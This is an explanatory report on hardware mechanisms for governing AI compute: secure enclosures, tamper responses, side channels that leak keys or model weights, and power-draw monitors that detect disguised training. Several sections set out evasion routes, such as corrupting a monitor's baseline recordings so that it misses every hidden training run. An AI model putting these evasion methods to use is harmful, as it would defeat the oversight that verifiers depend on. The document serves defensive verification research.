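Whether embedded switches or a separate die is the better choice depends largely on who makes the accelerators. If the United States wanted to stop smugglers from using NVIDIA chips, it could probably work with NVIDIA, and embedded switches would be harder to remove than a separate die. If a treaty also had to cover accelerators designed in China, American and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust switches embedded by each other's companies. Both would find a jointly designed separate die easier to accept, but its security would depend on the enclosure.

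An active interposer falls somewhere between the two. It is a separate die, but in a design like ISEA the owner couldn't unplug it. An attacker would have to get inside the package or rebuild it, and ISEA's tests don't show how difficult that would be.

Designers could also combine the approaches. Petrie lists secure enclosures among the defences for embedded switches. Petrie and Aarne suggest one barrier at the surface of the chip and a larger one around it, so that an attacker would struggle to get tools near the inner barrier. This might be the strongest option, but it needs the accelerator maker's cooperation and a working enclosure.

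### Seals, meshes and enclosures that generate a key

The simplest enclosure is tamper-evident, with a seal that nobody can open and replace without leaving a trace. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Data centres typically have cameras already. Some older seals can apparently be defeated, but an owner would struggle to defeat those on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. Using several kinds of seal together would make this harder still.

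A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that are always on. In one common design, a thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls, and a circuit continuously measures its electrical properties. Drilling or cutting through the wall changes the measurements and triggers the response. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature. The enclosure needs a battery, or the owner could turn off the sensors by unplugging the machine. Petrie and Aarne recommend several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one.

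Radio waves could monitor a larger space. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) describes a system that continuously measures how radio signals travel inside a closed metal case. Inserting an object changes the signal and raises an alarm. The paper tests this on standard 19-inch servers, which makes it more relevant to data centres than a mesh around a small security chip.

The 2022 work assumed that attackers could not predict how their tampering would affect the signal. A follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), questions this assumption because a determined attacker might build or simulate a copy of the enclosure and study its behaviour. Under a compute-use policy, the owner might have thousands of identical enclosures to study.

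The enclosure can also generate the device's secret key from its own physical properties. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. It could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer embeds a conductive mesh in the enclosure. Small variations in production make each mesh electrically unique.
2. When the device starts, a circuit measures the mesh and calculates a key from the measurements.
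3. The device uses the key to sign reports and to decrypt data that it needs.
4. If someone has damaged the mesh, the measurements change and the device can't calculate the same key.

Because the key depends on the intact enclosure, this method doesn't need a battery. But generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Petrie and Aarne would therefore add active sensors with a response time closer to a millisecond. The key also has to exist inside the device while it is in use, when an attacker might read it directly or through a side channel.

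As soon as the device loses the key, it can no longer sign a valid report, which is enough for a usage log. Losing the key stops the accelerator from working only if the accelerator needs something that the key decrypts, such as its firmware.

### Heat and repairs

Manufacturers have used secure enclosures for decades to protect the hardware that companies use to store valuable cryptographic keys. AI accelerators are much harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. At that rate, the 72 accelerators in a rack would give off more than 86 kilowatts.

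If the barrier goes between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If it encloses both, the heat needs another way out. Air cooling needs openings, which an attacker could also use to reach the hardware. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect*, the documentation for a commercial cryptographic device, describes baffles behind the air vents that keep people from inserting objects. For accelerators, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metallised foam with no straight path into the enclosure, and using radio to check that nobody has altered the foam.

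Liquid cooling could use pipes that pass through a similar protective layer. Alternatively, the liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no coolant would have to cross the barrier. Petrie and Aarne present these as design options, not as systems tested with an accelerator.

The need for repairs is the other obstacle to using enclosures that nobody can open once the manufacturer has closed them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems.

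That is about one interruption per accelerator every five years, which would be tolerable if each accelerator had its own enclosure. When many accelerators share an enclosure, interruptions within it are more frequent. The table applies Meta's rate to enclosures of different sizes. The last column assumes, for illustration, that one interruption in ten needs a repair inside the enclosure.

| Accelerators in the enclosure | Time between interruptions | Time between repairs |
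|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 51 years |
| 4, as in one tray of an NVL72 rack | 15 months | 13 years |
| 72, the whole rack | 26 days | 8.5 months |

On these assumptions, a permanently sealed tray looks practical, but someone would have to open a sealed rack for repairs more than once a year. Each repair would give the owner a chance to interfere, unless the rule-setter sent an inspector or a trusted technician.

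Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the rack can keep working after several fail. This should be easier in an NVL72 rack, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where the accelerators form a grid and a failed one disrupts its neighbours' traffic.

Large enclosures are still attractive because they need less redesign of the accelerator and leave more room for cooling. But they also leave an attacker with fewer barriers to defeat. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators needs 100,000 enclosures if each accelerator has its own, but only about 1,400 if each rack has one. If it cost $100,000 to get into a rack undetected, the attacker would pay about $1,400 per accelerator.

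### What the enclosure does when it detects a break-in

The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure is protecting. To keep a model secret, the enclosure has to erase the model and the keys. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each device regularly send a signed signal that all is well, so that inspectors could investigate any device that stopped sending it. A device that has lost its keys can no longer sign the signal.

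If the accelerator can still work without its keys, enforcing a cap or a licence requires permanently damaging the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne discuss three ways to do this. Stored electrical charge could burn out critical circuits, and designers could add this mechanism to existing accelerators. Thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches inside the chip could make it unusable, but only if the accelerator's designer included them from the start. A more experimental idea is to destroy the chip with heat from a reactive material on its surface.

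*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a security conference talk, reported eight tests of small commercial explosives on an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Four destroyed the chip, while the others dislodged it, left it intact or had little or no clear effect. The talk called the method suitable for immediate deployment. That seems premature, because users would need permits and safety training, and nobody had yet built and certified a container that would make the devices safe to ship and handle without a licence.

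Any destructive response makes false alarms expensive. If each of 100,000 enclosures had one false alarm per century, the owner would lose 1,000 accelerators a year. Less sensitive sensors would cause fewer false alarms, but a careful attacker would be more likely to get past them. A tamper-evident seal avoids this problem because an inspector can examine a suspicious seal before anyone loses an accelerator.

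### How well today's protection would hold up

The best existing enclosures seem quite strong. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, that were rated Level 4, the highest security level in FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic devices. They found no public report of anyone breaking these four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. The manufacturers publish little about how the protection works, so outsiders can't easily judge it. This would be a problem for a treaty, because every party would want to examine the enclosure.

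Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate the extra cost per device, the *c* that matters most for caps and licences. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

AI accelerators have less physical protection than these specialised devices. Their main security feature is confidential computing, which isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and lets the hardware sign a report of what is running, a process called attestation. In 2025, researchers published low-cost physical attacks that broke confidential computing on Intel and AMD servers and the NVIDIA GPU attestation that depends on it. One of the attacks used about $50 of equipment. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD consider attacks requiring physical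 access out of scope.

Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its security notice about the latest of these attacks. After an earlier attack, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, according to SecurityWeek. That advice is reasonable for a cloud company protecting its customers' data, but it does not help a rule-setter whose adversary owns the machines.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for AI companies that want to protect their own models, and they don't consider the commercial features sufficient even for that purpose. They want accelerators to have tamper protection for the computing circuits and memory, and they advise AI companies to involve chip makers early because such features take years to develop.

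Companies are starting to work on enclosures for accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues cite TamperSec as an example. According to jonathan h, TamperSec's product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, and so stops people from stealing models or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. But this claim comes from a job advertisement, not an independent test.

Another response is to rely less on secret keys. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) addresses the concern that someone with physical access might extract a GPU's key. A GPU can show roughly where it is by replying quickly to servers at known locations, but if another device has its key, the reply may come from that device. The paper proposes identifying the GPU by small differences in its hardware instead. In small tests, this method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

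Checking an accelerator's fingerprint could help an inspector confirm that the owner hasn't swapped it for another. It can't replace an enclosure, because the owner might have disabled the trusted die on an accelerator whose fingerprint is still recognisable.

### Guarding the building instead

A data centre can also serve as the enclosure. This largely avoids the cooling problem, and technicians can replace broken parts under supervision. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that could use existing accelerators and, in principle, off-the-shelf parts. Guards, access controls and inspections would ensure that the monitoring equipment was correctly installed and connected, without anyone having to examine the silicon in detail. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* suggests combining confidential computing across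 the whole data centre with tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could access.

These systems, like the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, again require a guarded room. Anderson could take one for granted in 1972, but now the owner and the rule-setter have to guard it together. A company that needs a regulator's approval might agree to this, and so might states that have already accepted inspections, but smugglers would not. A state could also agree and later expel the inspectors. The rule-setter would know immediately that something was wrong, but the accelerators would keep working.

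## Side channels: signals that do not pass through the trusted die

Even if nobody tampers with the trusted die, it can inspect only the connections it sits on. An accelerator's power draw, heat, radio emissions and time per task also vary with what it is computing. The last of the six premises is that side channels like these carry no useful information.

They matter to a compute-use policy in three ways:

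- The accelerator may use a side channel to send information that the trusted die would have blocked.
- The trusted die may reveal its own secret keys through a side channel.
- The rule-setter may use a side channel to check what the accelerator is doing.

Remedies for side channels can conflict. Keeping power draw constant regardless of the computation would protect the keys in a trusted die, but doing the same on an accelerator would prevent the rule-setter from using power draw to learn what the accelerator is computing.

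The original interposer designers excluded side channels in 2019, and Talukdar and colleagues warn that an untrusted user might exploit them.

### Separate dies share power and heat

Dies in the same package usually draw power through the same network of wires. When one die suddenly works harder, the voltage reaching its neighbours dips slightly. A die could deliberately send messages through these dips, making them a covert channel. *Covert Channel Communication as an Emerging Security Threat in 2.5D/3D Integrated Systems* (Miketic, Dhananjay and Salman, 2023) describes several ways such channels could threaten packages with more than one die.

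Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer, in *Reading Between the Dies*, measured how much information can cross between dies this way. They used five large reprogrammable chips, each with three dies on a passive interposer. One chip was on a local test board, two were in Amazon's cloud and two were in Huawei's. With a sender on one die and a receiver on another, the channel carried 4.6 megabits per second, and more than 97.6% of the bits arrived correctly. They did not modify the boards or need physical access to them. The signal was weaker between the two outer dies than between neighbours, but still readable.

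The experiment shows that putting circuits on separate dies does not fully isolate them. Even if an interposer like ISEA blocked every message between two malicious chiplets, they might still be able to communicate through their power supply. The sender and receiver in the experiment were cooperating, so it does not show that one die could steal secrets from another at the same speed.

Heat is a much slower channel. *Thermal-Aware 3D Design for Side-Channel Information Leakage* (2025) cites experiments in which temperature carried up to 12.5 bits per second between processor cores, even though the system strictly separated their work.

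Under a compute-use policy, the receiver doesn't have to be in the package. The owner controls the building's power and cooling and can put sensors anywhere outside the secure enclosure. Neither of these speeds is much evidence of how fast a signal could travel that far.

### Messages hidden in permitted traffic

An accelerator could also hide a message in the timing or contents of traffic that the trusted die allows through.

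Re-timing removes most of the information carried by the gaps between messages. The device holds traffic in a buffer and releases it on a fixed schedule. Rewriting replaces the parts of a message that the sender can choose freely, such as the padding that brings a short message up to a minimum length. The device fills them with fixed values, or with random ones that the sender does not control. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the edge of a data centre does both.

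Re-timing would be much harder between accelerators. Holding ten milliseconds of traffic takes a buffer of 125 megabytes on a link of 100 gigabits per second, but would take up to 36 gigabytes on a Rubin GPU's NVLink connections. A chatbot's users would not notice a ten-millisecond delay, but accelerators exchange partial results many times in each training step, so delaying every exchange that long would slow training badly. An Interlock between accelerators could probably re-time traffic only over much shorter periods, which would leave more room for hidden signals.

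Rewriting has a different limit, because it can't change the content that the recipient needs. A language model's answers have to reach the customer as they are. The verifier can rerun some of the computations to see whether the answers are genuine, but may have to tolerate small differences caused by rounding. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the total is:

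200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the data centre in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is fully busy and the operator controls every answer. The leak would shrink towards zero if the computations were exactly repeatable, because the verifier would no longer have to tolerate differences.

The operator could also send a signal by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 1,000 bits per day from the same data centre, and suggest looking for suspicious failure rates. They think preventing every bit from escaping is probably futile.

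### What a slow leak is enough for

The consequences of a side channel depend on how much information has to get out. The table compares a 256-bit secret key with the 810 gigabytes of weights in Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The four rates come from very different systems, so the table shows only the scale of the problem.

| Channel | Rate | Time to send a key | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
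| Model answers, whole data centre (estimate) | 40 megabits per second | 6 microseconds | 2 days |
| Shared power, between dies (measured) | 4.6 megabits per second | 56 microseconds | 16 days |
| Heat, between processor cores (measured) | 12.5 bits per second | 20 seconds | 16,000 years |
| Faked failures, whole data centre (estimate) | 1,000 bits per day | 6 hours | 18 million years |

All of these channels are fast enough to leak a key, so a policy that depends on keeping a key secret fails if the hardware that holds it is set up to transmit it. The two fast channels could also leak model weights, but the two slow ones would take too long.

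A cap on large training runs is more robust, because two clusters secretly training one model have to exchange gradients repeatedly. If each training step takes five seconds and the clusters exchange gradients only once every 500 steps, an exchange is due every 42 minutes. Sending 810 gigabytes of gradients through a leak of 40 megabits per second would take 45 hours, so the leak would have to be about 65 times faster to keep up. That margin is comfortable today, but better gradient compression would reduce it.

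Shutdown is more fragile if the trusted die enforces it by blocking traffic. An H100 running a model with 70 billion parameters sends out less than half a megabit of answers per second. A channel as fast as the one between the dies could carry all of them, and if it worked in both directions, the accelerator could keep answering questions after its licence expired. At the speed of the heat channel, it could send only one token every two or three seconds. Off-switches inside the accelerator avoid this problem because they stop the computation.

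A usage log can miss a hidden job whose useful result is short. A 100-character sentence takes about 800 bits, which could be leaked through faked failures in less than a day. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want both compute accounting and checks on what leaves the building.

### Keys that leak from the trusted die

A trusted die may leak its keys even when it works as designed. Its power draw changes slightly with the data it is processing, including the key. Someone who records its power draw over many operations may be able to work out the key.

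The accelerator might be well placed to pick up signals leaking from the trusted die next to it. *Spying Across Chiplets* (Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues, 2026) simulated a chiplet performing one small step of a standard cipher with an 8-bit key. A second chiplet, meant for wireless communication, sat 20 micrometres away. The signal that reached it was enough to recover the key in both arrangements tested.

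This simulation is weaker evidence than the measurements on reprogrammable chips. It used an 8-bit key, which has only 256 possible values, while real keys typically have at least 128 bits. It also simplified the shapes and materials and left out parts that real chips use to smooth their power supply. Di Natale and colleagues say that their results prove only that a leak is possible, and they advise caution about its strength.

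Designers have several general defences against side channels. Constant-time cryptography takes the same time whatever the key is, so an attacker cannot learn the key from the timing. Circuits can also even out the power draw and radio emissions. Petrie also suggests giving each security block its own secret, so that extracting one secret does not unlock the other blocks.

The most reliable defence is to keep no secret on the chip. Petrie's main design for embedded off-switches does this by storing only the authority's public key in each block.

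This works for licences but not for every policy. To sign a usage log, the die needs a private key, and an owner who obtained it could forge the log. To limit which accelerators work together, the Interlocks need secret keys to encrypt their traffic. Replacing those keys often would limit the damage from a slow leak, but the long-term private keys that the devices use to exchange new ones would still need protection.

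### Power draw as evidence of the accelerator's work

The physical connections that make isolation difficult can also help the rule-setter. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) uses the shared power supply to let one die check its neighbours. The checking die disturbs the supply at chosen frequencies, measures the response and compares it with a recording from a system known to be good. Any physical change to a neighbouring die or the interposer alters the response slightly, even if the change is an added circuit that is dormant. In tests on a reprogrammable chip with several dies, the method detected hardware Trojans and tampering with the interposer. It needs no data connection to the die being checked, but someone must first obtain a trustworthy recording.

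Power draw can also reveal what kind of work an accelerator is doing, and a probe around the power cable can measure the draw without relying on the accelerator's own counters.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped such a probe around the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. It could recognise training partly because the accelerator briefly draws less power whenever it updates the model's weights.

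Another 680 recordings captured training disguised as inference in four different ways. The classifier was tested on each disguise after learning from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief drop in power raised the figure for the fourth disguise to at least 98%.

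Disguises also slow the owner's training. In the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, training speed fell by 28–69%, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Even a disguise that works may therefore make a secret training run much more expensive.

### The H200 supply-current study

A classifier that learns to recognise training may miss training that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. In November 2026, Kimpson tested the opposite approach, a monitor that learns only the owner's declared work and flags anything else.

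The experiment used one H200 and a small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing tokens and sitting idle. The monitor worked as follows:

1. It learned the patterns of declared work from one set of recordings.
2. It used a second set of declared work to decide how unusual a pattern had to be before it counted as suspicious.
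3. It then examined the current in overlapping windows of five seconds.
4. It raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked suspicious.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a separate day of recordings, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of three seconds.

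The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The accelerator was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no false alarms while the accelerator was generating tokens, but this part of the test lasted less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a rate of several false alarms an hour.

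The monitor is only as good as its recordings of declared work. Kimpson deliberately made them incomplete or corrupt to see what would happen.

| Recordings of declared work | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One false alarm |
| Idling and prompt reading missing from both sets | Flagged, but an alarm was often already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
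| Idling and prompt reading missing from the first set, idling included in the second | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Training mixed into either set | Some or all missed, depending on the amount | No rise in alarms |

A monitor that misses everything is more dangerous than one that constantly raises alarms. Constant alarms show the verifier that something is wrong, but a monitor that misses everything is as silent as one watching an honest owner. In the third case, the monitor had not learned idling from the first set, so it rated idling as unusual. The second set then led it to accept anything equally unusual, including model training.

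Training mixed into the second set had the same effect. When it made up about 5% of that set, the monitor completely missed one of the disguised runs. The verifier therefore has to make sure the owner can't train a model during the recordings.

The verifier can also test the monitor by openly running some training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, which flagged only 0.17% of such training. But the training used in the test has to resemble the disguised training the monitor is meant to catch. When training made up 5% of the second set, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so it would have passed a test that used only undisguised training.

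Recordings also need to span several days. When Kimpson used a few minutes of recordings from one session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of declared work on other days.

An alarm means only that the accelerator did something undeclared. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time that the accelerator did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Such alarms are acceptable if the owner has promised to declare everything, but a cloud company with thousands of customers would find that promise hard to keep.

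The study's main weakness is its small scale, since frontier training uses thousands of accelerators and much larger models. Kimpson also did not test the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, or one that the owner adjusts in response to the monitor.

Kimpson's approach still has an advantage over classifiers trained elsewhere. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to the new recordings, one flagged all the declared prompt reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the disguised training runs.

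### How much hidden work power draw can rule out

Recognising that an accelerator is training a model is a different task from measuring how much computation it did. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assume that the verifier knows the total energy an accelerator used and that the declared work ran. They calculate how much extra work could be hidden within that total.

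The difficulty is that an operation does not have a fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. In measurements on NVIDIA A100s, an operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The cheapest hidden operation, on 8-bit numbers, used about 0.51. The power that the chip uses for everything else was also uncertain, by about 41 watts. The energy limit on hidden work is:

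hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy + uncertainty in other energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Suppose the owner declares work that uses 42% of the A100's capacity, or about 1.31 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At that rate, the uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation adds up to 143 watts. With the other 41 watts, the verifier can't account for 184 watts, enough for 3.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> hidden operations per second. That is 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity, but the hidden work would fit in the remaining 58% of the chip's time if it used 8-bit numbers, which the A100 can process twice as fast.

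The upper bound on hidden work, 116% of the chip's capacity, is a worst case that an owner may not be able to achieve. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have used. The true maximum on their hardware is therefore between 41% and 116%. Even the lower figure is far too large for a trusted die to count operations from energy alone.

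The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier knows more:

| What the verifier knows, in addition to the row above | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it under the same conditions | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language-model computations tested | 7.1% |
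| The chip was already warmed up and in use | 5.9% |

The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which no available method can establish without relying on the owner. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work hardly lowers the limit, which stays at about 100%. The third row depends on an assumption about what the owner would want to compute. Kimpson and colleagues also took their energy readings from the chip's own counter, so they have not yet shown how accurate an outside meter would be.

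### Measuring a whole data centre

Measuring power at the edge of a data centre would need far fewer probes, but the signals of many accelerators would blend together. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Many ordinary industrial sites use as much, so an observer can't tell from the size of the load that the site is training AI. An owner could also generate electricity on site, where the grid operator can't measure it.

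The rhythm of the power load may reveal more than its size, because accelerators in a large training run repeat the same steps together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same researchers as the energy calculation, describes a method for finding this rhythm among the smaller jobs in a data centre. According to Kimpson, the method detected training hidden in workloads declared as inference. But the power recordings were simulated, so the method still needs testing on a real data centre.

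Wherever the probe is, someone has to protect it from the owner. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require tamper-resistant equipment and probably continuous on-site monitoring, so a probe is best suited to a data centre that is already under inspection.
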